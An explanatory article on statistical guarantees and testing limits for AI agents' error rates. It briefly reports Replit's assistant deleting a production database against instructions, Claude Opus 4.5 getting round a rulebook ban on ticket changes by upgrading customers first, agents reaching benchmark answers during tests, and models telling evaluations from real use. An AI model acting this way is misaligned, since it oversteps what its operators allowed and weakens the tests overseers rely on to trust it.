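# Formal guarantees and empirical evidence for the reliability of learned agents

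## What a guarantee about an agent's error rate says

A learned agent is a software system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal, receives the result of each, and acts according to its training instead of a hand-written program. Most such agents today consist of a language model with tools, such as a web browser or access to a database. Companies use them to change code and to deal with customers. The agents make mistakes, and since nobody wrote down the rule by which they act, developers cannot find the mistakes by reading it and test the agents instead. Statistics and learning theory also offer theorems that cap an error rate, or show that it cannot fall below some level, given assumptions about the data. Some of these ideas go back to the 1940s. How much the theorems add to testing depends on their exact statements, which are easy to misread.

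An agent that books travel for an airline's customers might be asked to move a Thursday flight to Friday. It looks up the reservation, checks the airline's rulebook, asks about the fare difference, changes the booking and confirms. Each of these actions is a *step*, and the whole attempt is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, learned in this case, that maps everything it has seen so far to its next action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent's last message, in which it may announce that it has booked the flight, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

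A *loss* is a number that measures how badly an episode went. The simplest loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so its average over some distribution of requests is the *error rate*, the probability that an episode fails. Other losses weight mistakes by severity. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a brain scan, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal result has a loss of 0.1. The paper calls the average loss the *risk*. In the airline example, a plain error rate counts a misspelt name and a double charge equally, while a weighted loss can count the double charge as worse.

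### The four parts of a guarantee

Suppose the developer tells the airline, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of requests will fail. To interpret this, the airline needs to know which quantity the 10% bounds, what the probability is taken over, what assumptions the guarantee depends on, and how likely the guarantee is to be false.

The error rate here is the share of episodes that fail. The same bound on the share of steps that fail would be a much weaker guarantee for a booking that takes twenty steps. The 10% is an *upper bound*, a number that the error rate does not exceed. A *lower bound* is a number that the error rate does not fall below, and is mainly useful for showing that some level of reliability is unachievable.

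The probability covers two separate draws. The developer first draws, say, 500 past requests, runs the agent on them and has people label each result. The second draw is the new customers who arrive later. The 10% applies to these new customers and is the *risk target*, written α, which is the error rate the airline is willing to accept. The remaining 5% applies to the 500 requests, which may by bad luck have been easy and made the agent look better than it is. The probability of being misled in this way is at most δ, the *failure probability of the guarantee*. Bates and colleagues combine both numbers in one definition, which requires the risk to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses α and δ in advance.

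δ limits how often the procedure produces false certificates over many uses, and it is not the chance that a particular certificate is false. If a hundred airlines each test their own agent on their own sample of 500 with δ = 0.05, on average at most five of them will compute an upper bound below their agent's true error rate. But if all hundred agents actually fail on 12% of requests, every airline that obtains a bound of 10% holds a false certificate, however few such airlines there are.

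Some guarantees have no separate δ. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases kept out of training, the *calibration set*, to attach a set of plausible answers to each prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the basic result: with n calibration cases, the set contains the right answer with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), barring tied scores. For α = 10% and n = 500, that is between 90% and 90.2%. This probability is an average over the calibration cases as well as the new one. A user has only one calibration set, and with an unlucky one, the predicted sets can contain the right answer less than 90% of the time in the long run.

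A bound can also be true but useless. From 20 failures in 500 requests, a standard inequality gives an upper bound of 9.5% at δ = 5%. From one failure in three requests, the same inequality gives 104%. This bound is *vacuous* because no error rate can exceed 100%, so the airline learns nothing from it. Similarly, conformal methods can produce a prediction set that is never wrong only because it contains every possible answer.

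### What the data have to be like

The usual assumption is that the cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution, independently of the others. Often it is enough for the cases to be *exchangeable*, a weaker condition which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Suppose the airline draws 500 of last month's requests at random, without replacement. The draws are not independent, since each one changes which requests are left, but they are exchangeable, since every order is equally probable. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that the common form of conformal prediction needs only exchangeability.

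These conditions place no restrictions on the model, which can be arbitrarily inaccurate. Bates and colleagues note that its training data may also come from a different distribution. Only the calibration cases and the cases in use must share a distribution.

They are also easy to violate without noticing. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, simulated probation officers who cite an offender with probability 0.50 if they cited the previous one and 0.10 if they did not. In a sample of 100 cases with 17 citations, the textbook formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.038. The correct figure is 0.058, about 50% larger. When the decision depended instead on one of the last four cases, picked at random, the correct figure rose to 0.062, while the correlation between neighbouring cases fell to about 0.12, which an analyst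 would probably miss. Bookings could well behave like this. If the reservation system slows down for an hour, failures come in runs, and 500 requests carry less information than 500 independent ones.

Another problem is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in the test and those in use. A real counterpart to the airline example is τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 of its tasks in which the simulated customer is instructed to press for something the rulebook forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The sample is small, and a language model did the judging. Still, if an airline's customers learned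 that pushing works, the two agents would perform very differently, and a guarantee computed on customers who pushed less would not cover the change.

### On average, or for each task

The guarantees so far are about averages over all customers, not about any particular customer. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, with ranges that are right 95% of the time. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% overall, if they were right often enough for older patients. Likewise, a travel agent that succeeds on 95% of requests may fail on every booking with an infant. Statisticians call a guarantee about the average *marginal* and a guarantee that holds for each case *conditional*.

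A customer would want the conditional version, but it cannot be achieved without further assumptions. If requests vary continuously, the exact request has never occurred before, and the data cannot rule out a sudden jump in the error at that point. Barber and colleagues restate the theorem for prediction intervals: a method that is valid for almost every case, whatever the distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length, except for cases that recur with positive probability. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from this impossibility and looks for relaxed versions of the guarantee.

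One relaxation requires validity in every subgroup above a certain size. A crude way to achieve this is to tighten the overall guarantee. If a group makes up 10% of requests and the overall error rate is at most 0.5%, then the group's error rate is at most 5%, even if every error falls inside it. So with this method, guaranteeing 5% for every group at least that large requires guaranteeing 0.5% overall. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction intervals, no distribution-free method does substantially better. One can do better by restricting the groups in advance, for example to patients similar to the one in the room or, in the airline's case, to infants and group bookings. How much stricter the overall guarantee must be then depends on how rich the family of groups is.

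An agent can succeed at a request once and fail at the same request later, so each task has its own success rate. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest has the same 20% error rate as one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. But the chance of five successes in five attempts at a random task, called pass^5, is 80% for the first agent and 33% for the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point against average scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and measure consistency by running each task five times. Their index is 1 if every task always has the same outcome and 0 if every task has a 50% chance of success. In Princeton's table of such results, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, two agents with similar accuracy, 72.3% and 73.8%, score 0.58 and 0.46 respectively. Repeated runs estimate success rates only for the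 tasks in the test, which usually don't include the next customer's request.

### Proof, estimate and record

An airline might support a claim about its agent's error rate with a theorem that bounds the rate under stated assumptions, a test result with a confidence interval, or just its records, such as 1,100 failures in 40,000 requests last year.

The airline can count from last year's records how many customers it owes an apology, without statistical inference. Berk and Freedman discuss a similar case, in which a women's shelter counts how many residents want restraining orders. The shelter can use the count to plan for those residents, but the count implies nothing about future ones. Putting a standard error on such a count is a problem because the formula assumes random sampling from a population. If there was no sampling, the analyst has to imagine both the sampling and the population,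 and Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary."

A confidence interval is often regarded as empirical, but it is a theorem applied to data. The inequality behind the 9.5% above is proved for independent draws and a bounded loss, and Bates and colleagues use it as one way to build their formal guarantee. The evaluator also chooses which quantity the interval estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different intervals. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

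So formal and empirical support differ in degree, according to how many assumptions a claim needs and whether anyone can make them true. The airline can satisfy the assumption of random sampling by drawing its test requests at random from last month's log, but it can't yet draw from next month's. Some methods prove properties of a system without sampling, but Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that they either scale poorly to modern models or need a precise specification of correctness. A criterion such as "the customer got the trip she wanted" is not that precise.

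### What counts as an error

These guarantees assume that the labels are correct. Every bound on an error rate covers only what the grader marks as an error, and a better theorem does not remove this limitation. If the grader wrongly passes a share η of all episodes, the true error rate can exceed the measured one by as much as η.

In τ-bench η was large. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. The customer asks to change a ticket that the rules do not let anyone change, and the agent should refuse. The grader compared final results, so an agent could pass these tasks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. A confidence interval around that 38% could be statistically correct even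 though the agent never answered a customer. The paper separates two conditions that a test can violate. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested, which the empty-response agent lacks. *Outcome validity* means that a pass from the grader indicates success.

Labels also record some failures wrongly. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the rulebook, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, average pass^5 across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty half. That is consistent with tasks that no agent could pass, but Kirgis and colleagues also began their search among tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find wrongful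 failures than wrongful passes. An earlier audit, which Rabanser and colleagues relied on, found 24 faulty tasks. Sierra has since added a broad set of corrections.

Better labels would not settle every case, because people sometimes disagree about what the agent should have done. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 handled requests from customers who wanted to change basic economy tickets, which the rulebook forbids. The rulebook does let these customers change their cabin class, and it allows flight changes on tickets in the higher class, so the model upgraded them first. This was graded as a failure because the correct response was supposed to be a refusal. Anthropic describes one such episode as a better solution for the user, but the airline might well see it as lost revenue. According to passages from the model's documentation quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour went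 away when the rulebook stated that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification.

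## Counting failures in tests

A developer can estimate how often an agent fails by running it on a sample of tasks and counting the failures. The number of independent episodes mostly determines how low a failure rate the count can support, and the calculation is simplest when no episode fails.

### When no episode fails

Suppose the airline's agent fails on a fraction p of requests, and the developer tests it on n requests drawn independently from those the airline receives. The agent completes all n with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below δ whenever p is greater than 1 − δ^(1/n). If it completes all n, the developer can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most 1 − δ^(1/n).

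At 95% confidence this bound is almost exactly 3/n, because δ is 0.05 and the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A test of 500 requests with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.6%. To certify at most one failure in 10,000, the developer needs 29,956 episodes without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this to about 46,000, so most of the episodes are needed because the target failure rate is so low.

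The price of 30,000 episodes varies widely. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, or $150,000 to $450,000 for the whole test. But the paper's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, about three cents each, and at that price the test would cost about $900. If a person grades the results at five minutes each, that adds 2,500 hours of work. An automatic grader is cheaper, but if it catches only 80% of failures and misses the rest at random, the developer needs 37,500 clean episodes instead of 30,000. If it never detects some type of failure, running more episodes won't reveal failures of that type.

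Good agents often fail this test. An agent that fails once in 30,000 episodes is three times better than the claim requires, yet it has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need to fail only about once in 285,000 episodes. Developers may therefore be tempted to repeat the test after a failure, perhaps with a small fix. An agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes passes a single attempt 5% of the time, but it passes at least one of 20 attempts 64% of the time. Developers therefore have to choose the number of episodes in advance and report every attempt.

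### When some episodes fail

If k of the n episodes fail, the *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ. It solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. For k = 0 only the first term remains, and the solution is the bound for a clean test. With one failure, certifying an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 episodes, and with three failures it takes about 78,000.

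Bhardwaj describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as exact, meaning it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. The true error rate exceeds the bound with probability at most δ, whatever n and p are. In small samples the interval is often wider than necessary, so *AgentAssay* uses an approximate interval by default and Clopper-Pearson for formal guarantees.

*Hoeffding's inequality* covers a wider range of losses. For independent episodes with any loss between 0 and 1, it bounds the expected loss by the observed average plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The airline's bound of 9.5%, from 20 failures in 500 requests, came from this inequality. It allows for the largest variance such a loss can have, that of a fair coin toss, but the outcomes of an agent that fails on 4% of requests vary much less.

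| Failures in the test | Clopper-Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 in 500 | 0.60% | 5.5% |
| 20 in 500 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 0 in 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.71% |
| 3 in 30,000 | 0.026% | 0.72% |

Certifying a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 150 million episodes without a failure. This makes it a poor choice for counting rare failures, but it still works when some failures count more than others, as when an airline weights a double charge more heavily than a misspelt name. The binomial formula does not apply in that case.

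The two ends of a Clopper-Pearson interval can also show whether a test was large enough. Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail, for tests with too few runs to separate a real difference from noise. For 20 failures in 500 requests, the 95% lower bound is 2.7% and the upper bound is 5.8%. An airline that accepts a 10% error rate can pass the agent, one that accepts only 2% can fail it, and one that accepts 5% needs more data.

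Bhardwaj is mainly concerned with whether an agent has become worse after a change. He estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. This estimate fits a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% against a known baseline. A fall from 50% to 40% takes about twice as many runs, because outcomes vary more when the success rate is near 50%.

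### Many runs of few tasks

These formulas count independent episodes. Developers often have few tasks and run each of them several times, and runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of one task, then K runs of each of T tasks estimate the overall error rate about as precisely as

TK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent episodes. This is the *effective sample size*. It equals TK when all tasks are equally hard, and only T when each task always has the same outcome.

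Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times, for a total of 130 runs per agent. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for one of these agents. Comparing the variation within tasks with the overall variation gives a correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) of about 0.73, so the 130 runs provide as much information as about 33 independent episodes. Running each task 100 times would raise this number only to 35.

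The loss can be much greater in a test for rare failures. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 episodes without failure, running each of 300 tasks 100 times. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the test contains only 300 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%.

Repeated runs have other uses, and Rabanser and colleagues designed their study around them. They argue that average accuracy omits much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability, and they divide what it omits into four dimensions with twelve metrics. The final version of the paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted τ-bench and the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants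 that requires web browsing and work with files. The researchers also reworded each task five times, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. A language model judged the safety violations. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure | Range over 15 agents |
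| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether outcomes, types of action, order of actions and use of resources repeat across runs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines both | 0.43–0.84 |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, format changes and rewording | 0.84–0.99 |
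| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are | 0.77–1.00 |

Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Safety is excluded because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved slightly over 24 months of progress in capability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

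Some of this flatness comes from the scales. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that older model an accuracy of 20.5%, but its outcome consistency is 0.76, close to GPT-5.2's 0.80, because an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. Its robustness is higher than GPT-5.2's, at 0.98 against 0.92, because robustness is the share of normal accuracy that remains under disturbance, and Claude 3 Haiku's normal accuracy was already low. The individual dimensions are more informative than the average. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks and scored 0.38 on predictability, while GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5% and scored 0.69.

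The final version also corrected two errors. The earlier formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes and one failure. Agents had also been able to reach GAIA's answers during the test, so they may have passed some tasks by looking up the answers. Neither correction changed the general trend. But the study is too small to support claims about rare failures. An agent that succeeded on all 26 airline tasks could still have an error rate of 10.9% on new ones, and for an agent with a perfect score on GAIA, the rate could still be 1.8%.

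### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below one in 10,000. The most often quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this number is not absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

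Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate this sort of rate. They treat the software as a black box that fails on each input with a constant probability. For the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight to be 10⁻⁹, the mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours. A test of one copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before the first failure. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and they write that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies. By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure.

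Developers usually fix the software when it fails, and statistical models can extrapolate from the growing intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

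Testing can be practical in one exceptional case, when a system rarely receives inputs in use and engineers can test each one quickly. A system that receives one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. Flight control software falls outside this exception because it receives ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the data. If the observer starts with a particular form of complete ignorance and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). For t = t₀ this is one half, so a billion hours without failure give only an even chance of another billion. A stronger prior belief would reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion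 would then depend mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours must already believe so before the test.

They also examined possible sources of such a belief. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Building several versions and comparing their outputs helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are hard for every version. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Combining these kinds of evidence permits stronger claims, but does not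 strengthen them by enough orders of magnitude.

Engineers responded in opposite ways. Looking back after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe critics who think probabilities are the wrong measure for design faults and who would rely on better engineering practice without quantifying the result. Others had used the argument to defend existing certification, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two camps disagree about which practices make accidents rare enough, which is itself a question about probabilities. They would also accept weaker initial requirements for some systems, as an open political decision about acceptable risk.

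Cheaper computing has weakened part of the original argument, since developers can now run very long simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but point out that confidence in the results is then limited by doubt about whether the simulator and the grader are right. They also say that the limit on what testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford, and reject the common reading that they had fixed it at a figure such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate in this way. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue instead for designing systems simply enough for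 formal proof, which is hard to apply to a policy that was learned rather than written by a person.

For ordinary bookings, the airline can run enough tests, since 30,000 episodes are feasible and one failure in 10,000 is probably acceptable. Testing is harder for severe failures, which must be much rarer. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against instructions. To show that this happens less than once in ten million episodes, a developer would need 30 million episodes without such a failure, or some way to extrapolate to failures that never occurred in the test.

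Road accidents are frequent enough that a company such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, can count its cars' injury crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers. A count of k independent events has a typical sampling error of about 1/√k of the count, so a hundred crashes determine the crash rate to within roughly 10%, regardless of how many miles the cars drove. The comparison depends on which human drivers the company chooses as the baseline, and a record that spans software updates does not give the crash rate of any single version.

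Even a very long record of this kind would fall short of aviation's standard. Suppose the cars had driven 270 million miles at an average of 20 miles an hour, or about 13.5 million hours, without a certain type of accident. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on the rate of that accident of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 200 times the 10⁻⁹ that aircraft have to meet. Such evidence also comes from cars already on public roads, whereas Butler and Finelli asked what a developer can show before release.

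### When tests differ from use

All these bounds assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests in use. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests in the airline's log is to rebook after a mass cancellation, and the developer draws 1,000 tests from that log. There is a 90% chance that the tests contain no such request. A stormy winter then raises the share of these requests to 20%. An agent that handles them well and one that handles them badly would usually have had identical test results.

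Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into a lower bound on the error of any estimate. Let r be the frequency of the rare condition in the tests, u its frequency in use, and L the *loss gap*, the difference between the agent's average loss under the condition and its average loss otherwise. For the worse of two possible agents, the expected error of an estimate from n random tests is at least

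(uL/4) · (1 − r)^n.

If n times r is at most 1/6, this is at least 5/24 times uL. For the airline, n times r is 0.1, which meets this condition. If the bad agent fails 50 percentage points more often on storm requests than on others, the two agents' error rates in use differ by ten percentage points. Any estimate of the error rate will then be off by at least 2.1 percentage points on average for one of the agents.

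The proof uses the statistician Lucien Le Cam's method of reducing estimation to telling two possibilities apart. Srivastava considers a safe agent and an unsafe one that behave identically except under the condition, so their average losses in use differ by at least uL. An estimate closer to the wrong agent's value is off by at least uL/2. The proof treats the two agents as equally probable before the test. With probability at least (1 − r)^n, the condition never occurs in the test, so the results don't distinguish the agents and any guess is wrong half the time. Multiplying uL/2 by (1 − r)^n/2 gives the bound. The constant could be twice as large, because when the results are identical for both agents, a single estimate's errors for the two agents sum to at least uL and so average at least uL/2.

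The theorem applies when the developer draws tests at random from a distribution in which the condition is rare, sees only the agent's outputs, and has no sample from actual use. It also requires that the developer's knowledge does not rule out either agent. It is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that a particular agent has such a weakness. Srivastava proves a much smaller lower bound, with r in place of u, for developers who choose each test based on earlier results.

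Srivastava calculates that it takes 2,996 random tests to have a 95% chance of encountering a one-in-1,000 condition at least once, which matches the rule of three's estimate of about 3,000. But one encounter is not enough to estimate how often the agent fails under that condition. If the developer suspects that storms will matter, writing storm requests on purpose takes much less effort.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out how much a well-chosen test can achieve. They assume that the developer knows several distributions of tasks in advance, such as the mix of requests in each season, and wants to estimate the agent's expected loss on each. The method draws every test from one common distribution. To estimate the loss for a given season, it weights each result by the probability of that request in the season divided by its probability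 in the test. The weighted average is correct for every season, but large weights make it noisy.

How noisy depends on the χ² divergence between the season's distribution p and the test distribution q, which is the average of (p/q − 1)² over requests drawn from q. Wu and colleagues define the *χ²-radius* V as the largest divergence to any of the distributions, after choosing the best possible q. To estimate the loss on all m distributions to within t, with failure probability δ, it is enough to run a number of tests proportional to

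(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / t².

In the airline's case, reweighting tests from the ordinary log is impractical because storm requests are 2,000 times as frequent in the bad winter, and the divergence is about 400. If the developer draws half the tests from the ordinary log and half from the winter mix, no weight exceeds 2 and the divergence is at most 1. Adding more seasons that overlap with these requires few extra tests, since m appears only in a logarithm. If the distributions have no requests in common, tests for one can't be reused for another, and in the worst case the number of tests grows in proportion to m. Wu and colleagues also prove that some dependence on V is unavoidable, under a condition that excludes extreme weights.

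The result holds for any agent, but applying it requires knowing the distributions, and an airline may not know what mix of cases it will see next winter. Methods that recalibrate a model's stated confidence after the distribution shifts also require some knowledge of the new cases.

Wu and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for claims that an agent follows a rule in every case, such as the claim that a program correctly adds any two 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ such pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The proof compares a perfect program with one that fails on a block of consecutive inputs at a random position. If the number of tests times the length of the block is at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs, the tests miss the block with a probability of at least 75%, and the two programs then produce the same results. A billion tests therefore cannot reliably distinguish a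 program that always adds correctly from one that gives 4.6 billion wrong answers. The argument holds even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. It also holds if the program is known to be simple, because a short program can check whether an input lies in a block.

Those 4.6 billion failures matter less to an airline than their number suggests, because they are only about one in four billion of all pairs. Even a billion random tests without a failure give an upper bound of three in a billion. The rule of three already implied that T tests cannot exclude an error rate well below 1/T. The impossibility result adds that even cleverly chosen tests can do better only with knowledge of the agent's structure. As an example of such knowledge, Wu and colleagues consider programs known to compute a parity function, which checks whether some subset of the input bits contains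 an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests expose a wrong one with a probability of 99.9%. Nobody has shown that language-model agents have a comparable structure.

An agent may recognise that it is being tested, and a developer cannot remove this difference between tests and use by sampling customer requests more carefully. Srivastava cites research on models that can tell an evaluation from real use. Recognising a test makes the result weaker evidence, though it does not imply that the agent behaves worse with real customers. Suppose an agent passes all 500 test cases but suspects a test in 90% of them, and hardly ever suspects one in use. Only 50 of the cases then resemble use in this respect, and the upper bound on the failure rate from those 50 alone is 5.8%, compared with 0.6% from all 500.

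## Error bounds computed from a language model's training data

Tests on fresh tasks are expensive, and a language model's developer already has far more training data than any test will provide. The model learned by predicting each of billions or trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from the text before it. Learning theorists have long asked whether they can bound a model's performance on new data using its training data alone. The average loss on the training data, or *training loss*, is not enough to give such a bound, because training selects the model for low loss on those data. A look-up table that stores every training case has a training loss of zero but may fail on everything else.

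Such a table is also very long. A family of bounds builds on this observation by showing that a model that fits its data and takes few bits to write down must do nearly as well on new data.

### Paying for a model in bits

Suppose the n training cases are independent draws from one distribution and every loss lies between 0 and 1. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code that represents each model h that training could produce as a string of C(h) bits, where no string is the beginning of another. For any such code, the numbers 2^(−C(h)) add up to at most 1. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of the following bound, stated here in bits.

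1. Take one model, chosen without the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true loss exceeds its training loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. Give each model its own share of the failure probability, δ · 2^(−C(h)), so that models with short codes get larger shares. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives a margin for each model.
3. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the *union bound*. The probability that any model exceeds its margin is therefore at most δ times the sum of all the 2^(−C(h)), and so at most δ.

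With probability at least 1 − δ, the margins hold for all models at once, and therefore for whichever model training picks:

true loss ≤ training loss + √( (C(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For a model compressed to 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) and trained on a million documents, the margin is about 5.9, which is vacuous. With a billion data points, it is about 0.19. Reducing it to 0.1 requires about 35 data points per bit of the compressed model.

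The look-up table needs about n bits to store n random yes-or-no labels, which makes the margin 0.59, so the bound stays above the table's true error rate of 50%. If the developer fixed the model before drawing the data, C(h) is zero and the formula becomes Hoeffding's bound for a held-out test. The term C(h) · ln 2 therefore widens the margin to account for judging a model on data that helped to choose it.

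*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research and compare their models on a shared validation set. If the set has 10,000 cases and the final model depends on it only through a 100-bit description, the model's true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most 6 percentage points above the measured one.

### Distributions over models

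*PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise the compression bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The developer chooses a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training returns a second distribution Q instead of a single model. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) · ln( Q(h) / P(h) ), summed over all models h.

It is zero when Q equals P, and large when Q favours models that P made improbable. In the version stated by Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, the average true loss of models drawn from Q is at most their average training loss plus

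√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2n) ).

If Q puts all its weight on one model h and P(h) is 2^(−C(h)), the divergence equals C(h) · ln 2, and the result matches the compression bound except for a small logarithmic term.

Xu and Raginsky developed a related bound from the *mutual information* between the training data and the learned model, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between true and training loss is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the mutual information and n is the number of training examples. The bound applies to the average over possible training sets, so it has no δ. Computing the mutual information exactly would require the distribution of the data, which developers do not know.

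Madras and colleagues apply PAC-Bayes to prompts, the written instructions that a model receives. Choosing a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so only the prompt has to be encoded. They searched for a prompt for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They set P to the probability that a language model gives to a prompt after reading a short description of the task. "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits to encode. With 150 to 300 labelled comments, the upper bound on its error rate was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its error rate in a test was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, took 120 bits and had a vacuous bound of 163%.

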